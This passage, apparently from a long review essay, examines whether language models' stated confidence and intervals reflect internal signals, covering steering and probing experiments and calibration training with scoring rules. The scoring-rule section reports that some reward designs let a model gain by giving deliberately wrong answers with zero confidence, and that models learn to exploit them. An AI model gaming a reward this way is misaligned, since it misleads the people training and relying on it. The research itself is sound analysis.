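The sampling settings also affect how widely the answers spread. Suppose the hundred answers in the first example are single tokens and follow a roughly normal distribution. Halving the temperature would narrow their central range from 40–90 to about 47–83, and at a temperature of zero all the answers would be identical. Piskorz and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 but sampled each token only from the most probable tokens, which together held 95% of the probability. This removes some of the rare answers that determine the outer bounds.

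Training can sharpen a distribution in the same way without adding any knowledge. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, cubing these and rescaling them gives about 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The order is the same, but the model now appears far more certain. An interval that matched the original distribution would be too wide for the sharpened one.

The answer distribution can also be narrow for a good reason. If a user asks a model a hundred times at what age a 40-year-old man will die, it might always answer between 78 and 82, because those are sensible best guesses. A 90% interval for his age at death should still span several decades. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) draw a related distinction in *Certain but not Probable?* between a model's certainty about its output and the probability of an event. A model should be certain of the answer "one in six" when asked for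 the chance of rolling a six, but it should give each number the same probability when asked to simulate the roll.

A stated interval that is wider than the spread of the model's sampled answers may be the better estimate of uncertainty. A much narrower interval is harder to justify because the model often gives answers outside it, though the samples may vary for reasons unrelated to the fact in question. When the interval and the spread differ, only questions with known answers can show which is more reliable.

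Agreement between a model's stated interval and its own answer distribution does not show that either is right. In Podolak and Verma's example, the model's most frequent answer is probably wrong, because Babbage was most likely born in London.

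## What happens inside the network when a model states its confidence

The most demanding of the four tests described earlier for a genuine interval is whether an internal signal causes the stated numbers. The experiments below test this for stated confidence in short answers, not for stated intervals.

### Imitation or self-evaluation

On one view, a stated confidence is just more text. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model learns from its training text how people talk about their confidence, but not how often that confidence is justified. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside, for instance from correcting the model's numbers against known answers. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for a rival class of models trained on numerical records.

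The evidence they cite on this point is about behaviour, such as overconfidence and self-assessments that get worse on unfamiliar material. It doesn't settle the matter, because everyone agrees that the number is text. A weather forecaster also learned to say "70%" from other people, and the number can still depend on the forecaster's evidence.

The opposing view is that the model evaluates its answer internally and the number it states reflects that evaluation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested two versions of this idea. The model might work out its confidence only when prompted for it, or it might do so automatically after answering, store the result and retrieve it later. They also tested whether the stored result is just a summary of the answer's token probabilities.

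### Five interventions on Gemma

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind. The company employs all the paper's authors, as they disclose.

The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma then wrote its choice.

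The network keeps a hidden state for every token and updates it in each of 62 layers. The order matters because attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, only carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the line break therefore can't depend on the request that follows it. But the prompt opened by saying that a question and a previous answer would follow, which may already have hinted at an evaluation.

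Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence was moderately informative, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

**Steering** adds a chosen direction to a hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average from 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't simply reflect correctness. They then ran the model with

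h′ = h + α · v,

where h is the original hidden state, v is the difference between the averages, rescaled to 3% of the typical size of a hidden state, and α is the strength. Adding v at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the final colon, steering worked best later, in layers 30–35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break. This counts against the idea that the model has no usable confidence signal until the prompt asks for one.

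**Patching** tests whether one hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour. The experimenters overwrote the answer with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at the line break in a single layer, leaving the answer overwritten. In layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none. The line break can therefore supply part of the confidence by itself.

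**Noising** tests the reverse, whether the model's rating depends on that hidden state. The experimenters left the answer intact and replaced the state at the line break with the average state from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted Gemma's ratings, while the same replacement at the next token had no effect.

These results don't rule out that the line break stores only what the answer was, not how good it was. The experimenters tested this by **swapping** hidden states. They took the state at the line break in one question and inserted it into another question of similar length, without changing the text of the second question or its answer. Any foreign state may disturb the model, so they compared swaps between questions with the same confidence to swaps between questions with opposite confidence. Low-confidence states lowered high ratings and high-confidence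 states raised low ratings, by more than the same-confidence swaps did.

**Attention blocking** traces how information moves through the network by stopping one token from attending to another. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the colon from the line break. This order suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

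Kumaran and colleagues say these results rule out the possibility that the model calculates its confidence only when asked. That is a little strong, because information may already have moved between tokens in layers before the block, and they themselves advise caution about null results from this method. Information also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. In the longer prompt, stopping all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when the line break was the only later token that could read it. They describe stored confidence as the dominant pathway in their settings, not the only one.

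### More than a summary of token probabilities

To find out what the stored signal contains, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict stated confidence from two sources. One was a set of six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and their minimum. The other was the hidden state at the line break. They calculated

unique share = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities),

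where R² is the share of the variance in stated confidence that a probe explains. The token probabilities explained 10%. Adding the hidden state explained a further 38%. Stated confidence in Gemma is therefore much more than a readout of how probable the answer's tokens were.

The average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75. The stated confidence also reflects other things, such as how well the answer seems to fit the question, but they didn't make it a better predictor of whether the answer was right.

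A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. Probes could read stated confidence from the token after the line break, where steering, patching and noising had no effect. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the 38%.

The main pattern held when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, when the questions came from mathematics or the MMLU exam, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was weaker there. It held only partly for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping worked, but noising the line break had no effect. Probes found confidence information spread through the model's written reasoning, so it could probably reach the final colon from there. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation to explain. The same group ran all of these replications.

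### Components that push the number up

A model's stated confidence can still distort the evaluation stored in its network. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make stated confidence too high when the answer is wrong. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

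For each wrong answer, the experimenters made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the true answer. They measured the model's leaning towards high numbers as

leaning = average score of high numbers − average score of low numbers,

where the scores are the network's raw values for the next token, before it converts them to probabilities. They kept the cases in which inserting the truth sharply reduced this leaning. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

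The effect was concentrated in a small part of each network. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the leaning. Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and later layers, and they acted at the last token before the number. Within each model, mostly the same components mattered for all three sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues next subtracted an "overconfidence" direction, averaged from the selected cases, at the ten highest-ranked components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. The table shows the ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better for both. The steered figures use the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the same questions, so they make steering look somewhat better than it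 is.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
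| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved in the same way. On PopQA its ECE was 0.647 before steering and 0.068 afterwards, and on NQOpen it dropped from 0.626 to 0.109.

Steering greatly reduced overconfidence, but these results don't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both small models got about 20% of the NQOpen questions right. A model that stated 20% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After steering, Qwen scored 0.159 and Llama 0.199, so neither was meaningfully better than always stating 20%. Subtracting the same direction from every answer should mainly lower stated confidence on all of them.

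Developers who only want better-calibrated confidence scores can use Platt scaling, a simpler method that fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy on questions with known answers. In all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, it gave a lower ECE than their intervention, which they present as evidence about the mechanism rather than as the best available correction.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether these components respond to whether an answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen2.5-3B had answered "architect". Replacing that with the correct answer, "politician", lowered the leaning towards high numbers, but so did replacing it with "priest" or even "board game". Across many questions, the average drop was 8.5 for the true answer, 7.7 for a plausible wrong one and 8.7 for an irrelevant one. They conclude that the model is confident in what it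 said, whether or not it is true.

This is weaker evidence against self-evaluation than it seems. A model that represents Feilden as an architect should give low confidence to every other answer, including the correct one. Zhao and colleagues had also selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the same method found a different top ten components, with no overlap with the first ten. Those components might carry a more accurate evaluation, but the researchers did not examine them further.

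### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a network represents its chance of being right in the same way as the confidence it states. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, mainly as base models without further training. Unlike Gemma, these models rated their confidence without first answering the question.

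The experimenters measured accuracy by having a model answer each question 50 times. They trained two probes on the model's hidden states, one to predict that accuracy and the other to predict stated confidence. In Qwen, the probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions. The network therefore holds useful information about its chance of success before it starts to answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask about confidence.

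Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes in Qwen, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them almost as far apart as random sets.

Because the two directions are perpendicular, changing one signal need not change the other. The signals can still be related, just as height and weight lie on perpendicular axes of a graph even though taller people tend to weigh more. Steering confirmed that the confidence direction has its own effect. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% when steered down and 86% when steered up. The effect was much smaller in Qwen on questions about common misconceptions, where the same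 range of steering moved the average from 53% to 64%.

For each mathematics problem, the experimenters then used the accuracy probe to predict the model's chance of success, and steered its stated confidence towards that prediction. The ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The stated confidence was an average of 50 ratings per problem, so a single rating would be less reliable. The steered confidence is also largely the probe's prediction. The result shows that the information was available inside the model, but the experimenters had to extract it.

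Miao and Ungar also claim that reasoning about a problem makes the model's confidence and accuracy signals oppose each other. When Qwen only rated its confidence, the cosine between its confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they say they used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore comes from being asked to do both tasks, not from the reasoning itself.

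### Whether confidence affects what the model does

A real internal confidence signal might also influence decisions, such as whether to answer at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 four-option questions. All five authors are at Google DeepMind, and four of them also worked on the study of stored confidence.

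The models first answered every question, then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The probability it had given to its chosen answer in the first round predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability, after calibration, was about 77%.

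In the causal test, steering Gemma 3 27B towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of the questions, and steering it towards high confidence made it abstain on 7.0%, compared with 28.2% without steering. The effect is very large, but the steering direction came from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it may partly encode the decision to abstain. If it does, steering along it would change the abstention rate almost by definition. The analysis that attributes 67% of the effect to confidence has the same weakness, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

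In a separate run, GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen each rated in words their confidence in their first answers. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even after the analysis controlled for token probabilities and question difficulty, although they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the ratings only imitated human phrasing, there would be no obvious reason for them to predict a different decision made under a different prompt. This finding is a correlation, though, and some unmeasured feature of the questions could affect both the ratings and abstention.

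The models also responded to instructions about how cautious to be. When the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain below a given level of confidence, it abstained more often as that level rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence in an answer was 80%, it should have answered whenever the prompt required less than 80%, but it already abstained half the time when the prompt required 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the same prompt, so the experimenters tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most often when the prompt required 100% confidence.

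Probes in this study could read both stated confidence and token probabilities from Gemma's hidden state just before it answered. But in the trivia experiments, the position before the answer held little information about stated confidence, and interventions there did not change it. This may be because a model given four options can compare them before choosing, whereas a model answering an open trivia question has no answer to evaluate until it has written one.

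### A real signal, badly reported

The findings fit together if a model has an internal evaluation but compresses it and adds a large constant when it states a number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

stated confidence = 78% + 0.2 × internal confidence.

The model would state an internal confidence of 30% as 84%, and one of 80% as 94%. These ratings would rank the two answers correctly, and swapping the answers' internal states would swap their ratings, as in the Gemma experiments. But both answers would look nearly certain to a user. Steering every rating down by the same amount, as Zhao and colleagues did, would reduce the overconfidence, but the ratings would still be only 10 points apart, rather than 50 like the internal confidences.

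The source of the constant is less clear. One candidate is the reward models described earlier that favour high numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing versions of a model from successive stages of training. Preference training can't be the only cause of poor calibration, because the base models Miao and Ungar tested were also badly calibrated.

The internal evaluation may be inaccurate too. The experiments show that something stored after the answer helps to set the rating, but not that it estimates the probability that the answer is right. It could instead reflect how familiar the answer is, which would often match correctness but sometimes mislead. A model might well have learned from human text to rate familiar answers "Highly likely". This version of the imitation view is compatible with all of these results. The stronger claim, that the rating depends only on how people write,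 is hard to reconcile with the swaps, at least for the models tested.

### From one score to an interval

All four experimental papers study a single score or category for each answer. None of them has a model state an interval, so they can't show whether an internal signal sets the bounds in "23% (95% CI 14–31%)".

Going from a confidence score to an interval is a large step, because an interval needs a location, a spread and a level. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 60% that its estimate of 23% is right. For a quantity like this, "right" has to mean within some margin. If the margin is 1 percentage point and the model's belief follows a normal distribution, the matching 95% interval is about 21–25%. If the margin is 5 points, the interval is about 11–35%. Because the same score fits both intervals, a stored sense of "fairly sure" isn't enough to produce bounds. The model also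 has to adjust for the level, since an 80% interval for the wider belief would be about 15–31%.

The network may contain some of the information needed for a real uncertainty estimate, since the probes for number series described earlier could predict the spread of a model's answers before it wrote the first digit.

An adapted swap experiment could test whether such a signal sets the stated bounds. An experimenter would choose two treatments for which the model's sampled answers centre on 23%: a well-studied one with answers from 20% to 26%, and an obscure one with answers from 5% to 45%. While the model states an interval for the well-studied treatment, the experimenter would swap in the hidden state from the obscure one just before the lower bound. If a spread signal at that point sets the bounds, the interval should widen around the same centre. If both bounds move in the same direction,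 the swap has changed the centre instead. If nothing changes, the model may be using a default width, or the signal may be somewhere else. As a control, the experimenter would swap in states from other treatments with the same spread as the well-studied one, to measure how much any swap disturbs the interval.

Later numbers in an interval may also depend on the ones the model has already written. In Gemma's 0–100 ratings, the second digit depended partly on the first, and an interval has many more tokens. After writing "23% (95% CI 14–", a model could arrive at 31 just by placing the upper bound about as far from the estimate as the lower one. The experimenter would therefore also have to fix the lower bound at 14 and test whether the upper bound still responds to the inserted state.

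## Whether training can make the stated number informative

In the probing and steering experiments, researchers had to read a signal inside the network and adjust the model's stated confidence to match it. Training might teach a model to do this itself, if the reward depends on whether the model reports its confidence honestly.

Training language models to state their confidence goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own arithmetic answers, each labelled with a confidence based on how often GPT-3 got that type of question right. "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore be labelled with low confidence, because GPT-3 often got two-digit multiplication wrong. They described this method as less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which later researchers tried.

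### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The Brier score charges (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 0.6 and about 0.363 when it states 0.95. Understating the chance as 0.25 gives the same penalty as stating 0.95, because both are 0.35 away from 0.6.

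If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, whether the model states 60%, 95% or no number. Such a reward doesn't encourage honest numbers. PPO-M and PPO-C, described earlier, make the reward depend on the stated number, but they tie that number to preferences or a reward model's score instead of the correct answer.

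Using the Brier score alone creates a different problem. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% has no penalty, which beats 0.24 for an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the two rewards:

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

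This depends on the balance between the two parts. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which combinations are safe. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is 2p² − p, where p is the chance that the answer is right. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so on hard questions a model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. A logarithmic score causes the same problem, because an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of about −0.07. Tan and colleagues report that models can learn to exploit unsafe rewards on some questions in practical datasets.

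They also show that the penalties for wrong answers proposed by Kalai and colleagues lead to the same kind of reward. A model that states 60% is in effect answering every test whose confidence threshold is below 60% and abstaining on the rest. Averaged evenly over all thresholds, it earns 0.6 if the answer is right and loses 0.32 if it is wrong. If it states 95%, it earns 0.95 or loses 2.05, so it loses on average when the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

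### Training on missing evidence and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which ask a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt had eight paragraphs. A third of the prompts included both relevant paragraphs, a third were missing one, and a third were missing both. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

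For comparison, they trained the same base model for correctness alone. They also trained another copy of the base model as a classifier to judge whether the first model's answers were right. The table shows results on the kind of question used in training and on unfamiliar datasets (six for the HotpotQA run and five for the mathematics run).

| Training run | Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
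|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
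| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Correctness, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On familiar questions, RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. After training on HotpotQA for correctness alone, the model got the same scores as it would have by always stating 100% confidence.

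Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering the average confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with correctness-only training to 0.21 with RLCR, but a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would score about 0.24. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the confidence also carries some information about individual answers.

The gains partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, where RLCR improved on the base model's calibration and correctness-only training worsened it. An error of 0.21 is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. RLCR's advantage over a separate classifier was sometimes small. In the mathematics run, another classifier, trained on squared error, had an ECE of 0.27 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.25 for RLCR.

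The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. On HotpotQA, giving the correctness-only model that instruction reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's stated confidence in the different ones. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, so the model was still giving too much confidence to contradictory answers.

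### Larger models and other rewards

*CALIBER* tested the same reward on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the larger model had an ECE of 0.162 and an AUROC of 0.528 after correctness-only training, compared with 0.029 and 0.807 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same under both methods. *CALIBER* used these same test problems to choose which version of each model to report, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

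The models did much worse on SimpleQA, where they answered about 5% correctly. The RLCR models had an ECE of 0.546 at 7 billion parameters and 0.437 at 30 billion. CALIBER's own method reduced these to 0.296 and 0.399. In this method, the model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The reward compares the first confidence with the share of sampled answers that are right, and the second with whether the particular answer is right.

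Cohere's research division, Cohere Labs, ran this study on research versions of its models. The study shows that a developer has tried calibration training, but not that any released model has had it.

Training can also use a model's own answer distribution as the target. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches a calibrated measure of how much its answers vary. On trivia questions, this reduced the ECE from 42% to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% after training with the Brier score. On unfamiliar school mathematics, it reduced the ECE from 32.2% to 3.2%, while training with the Brier score gave no improvement (33.3%). The low error is encouraging, but a model that stated nearly the same confidence every time could also achieve it.

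The choice of proper scoring rule can also affect how well calibrated a trained model is, even though all such rules reward honesty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to give probabilities for news events. Training reduced the model's ECE from 0.110 to 0.043 with a logarithmic score and 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50%. The model's ability to rank events by likelihood improved much less, with AUROC rising from 0.725 to at most 0.751. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance.

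A user who needs very reliable answers may care more about how well stated confidence ranks answers than about average calibration. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each stated confidence relative to those the model gives to other questions. On mathematics tests, the model could answer 42% of the questions while keeping the error rate to 5%. With earlier methods that train stated confidence, it could answer at most 1% at that error rate.

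### Training with numerical answers

These rewards all apply to a single probability. The interval score would be a natural reward for stated intervals because honest bounds minimise its expected value. It also avoids the problem of deliberately wrong answers, since the model can't change the true value its interval has to cover.

Training on the interval score would reward a model for knowing more as well as for reporting its uncertainty honestly. If a model learns enough to halve the standard deviation of a normally distributed belief, the expected score of its honest interval also halves, and lower scores are better. Training would need to vary the requested confidence level, because a model trained only on 90% intervals could ignore the level. It would also need to keep a few very large quantities from dominating the reward, for example by scoring the logarithms of the quantities, as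 Qin and Andriushchenko did in their tests.

Researchers have used parts of this approach. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) describes training DeBERTa-v3, an older language model that doesn't write answers, to output confidence intervals, using a dataset of about 30,000 numerical questions. Larger versions of the model gave narrower intervals with less calibration error. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses a training reward that includes the interval score and separate terms for coverage and width, but its model analyses tables of data.

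Other experiments train the answer distribution. An ordinary reward for numerical accuracy, such as minus the squared error, encourages a model to give its average estimate every time, so the spread of its answers shrinks even when it is uncertain. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead score a group of sampled answers together:

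reward = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ · (average distance between answers).

Training then rewards each answer by how much it improves the group's score. If the truth is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8, the 8 has the largest squared error. It still earns a larger group reward than the 3, because it extends the group's range above 4 to include the true value.

Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict programs' running times and memory use, and the properties of molecules. They report better-calibrated uncertainty and more accurate predictions. For running times, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.66, compared with 0.60 when the model was trained with a squared-error reward.

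*GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a stated interval. It trained GPT-OSS-20B to forecast which of eight ranges a program's speed-up would fall into, with extra rewards for the quality of the whole predicted distribution. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) shows how to calculate any percentile from a trained model's digit probabilities without sampling. Software could use these percentiles to print an interval beside the model's answer, which may be easier than training the model to write the bounds itself.

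For some uses, a confidence score from another part of the training system may work better than the model's own statement. *From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal, which people with diabetes use to choose an insulin dose. During training, a second network, the critic, learned to predict the reward each answer would earn. Because the reward depends on the size of the error, the critic's prediction can serve as a confidence score. It ranked estimates by reliability better than the models' stated confidence did.

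None of these experiments rewards a language model for the bounds it writes in an ordinary answer. The results for confidence scores suggest that such training could work, but they don't show how well it would transfer to unfamiliar quantities.

### A preregistered failure and a later rescue

Calibration training can also fail because of how the researcher chooses the examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single answer, a confidence that reflects how much ten sampled answers agree. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers, and its AUROC was 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

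Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and turned the number of correct ones into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Gemma was then trained on examples that paired its most common answer with the target. To avoid teaching it false answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions where the most common answer was right. Cacioli predicted that AUROC would rise on 1,000 new questions.

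It fell to 0.509, and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, this meant stopping the project. The filter had removed 893 questions, most with a target of 5%. Most of the remaining 1,107 had high targets, so Gemma could do well on them by stating 95% every time.

After seeing this result, Cacioli removed the filter and trained the model again. The AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control run with the targets shuffled among the questions, it was 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own target. With the unshuffled targets, Gemma gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so the stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones but was still too extreme. Accuracy remained about 7.5 points below the original level.

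The later result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. A researcher who has seen a failure can change many things, and one of those changes may work by luck or only for that model and dataset. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUROC, 0.13 to 0.20, accounts for chance in the choice of test questions but not for the decision to try a new design. The explanation for the failure is convincing, and the shuffled control helps, but Cacioli used one model and one training run and calls the result exploratory. A new preregistered test without the filter would be stronger evidence.

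"Distilling consistency" is also a problematic description of this training, because the targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, it was perfectly consistent, but its target was 5%. The training therefore taught Gemma to predict when it would be right rather than to report how much its answers vary.

### Self-knowledge or a rule about hard questions

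A model can learn to state well-calibrated confidence without assessing its own knowledge. It might learn that questions about minor drug trials are usually hard and questions about capital cities are usually easy. Its stated confidence would then be useful to readers, but it would be the same for a minor trial the model remembered perfectly as for one it had never seen. Lin and colleagues' labels have this limitation built in. Cacioli likewise warns that Gemma may have learned surface features of the questions it always got right or wrong.

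Testing a trained model on unfamiliar subjects can reveal that it learned only a narrow rule for stating confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni et al. (2026) found that a model trained with a logarithmic score was also better calibrated on new tasks, and they suggest that this reflects "general confidence awareness". It may, but a rule such as "obscure names and long calculations are hard" would also work on many new tasks. Transfer to new tasks is therefore better evidence that the model learned a broadly useful signal than that it gained self-knowledge.

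Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is more informative, because a rule based only on the question would give both answers the same confidence. CALIBER provides related evidence. On unfamiliar tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's second stated confidence was on average 5.0 points higher than its first when its answer was right, and 3.6 points lower when its answer was wrong. The second confidence therefore depends somewhat on the solution, although the changes are small. The model might still be judging the solution as an outside reader would, for example by noticing an obvious mistake.

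The clearest test would vary the model's knowledge while keeping the questions alike. After confidence training, an experimenter could invent 200 drug trials and fine-tune the model on the results of a random 100. For the other 100, the fine-tuning data would include only the manufacturer and year, so that all the drug names were equally familiar. The experimenter would then ask the model how much each drug reduced deaths. If stated confidence depends on whether the model has learned a result, it should be high, or the interval narrow, only for the first 100 trials. Confidence should be the same for both groups if it comes from a rule about obscure trials.

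Another test would compare two models with different knowledge. If the first model's confidence predicts the second model's errors just as accurately as its own, that confidence probably measures how hard the questions are in general. Altering the internal confidence signals described earlier would show whether the trained number depends on them.

Good coverage can't replace these tests, because software can produce it without changing the model. The correction that Epstein and colleagues used does this, and it gets its information about the size of the errors from the answer key, not from the model. Training with the interval score could likewise teach a model to give the same margin for every question, like the 26 points in the earlier example. Experimenters should therefore check whether the trained intervals score better than the best fixed margin, and then whether they narrow when the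 model learns the result of a particular trial.
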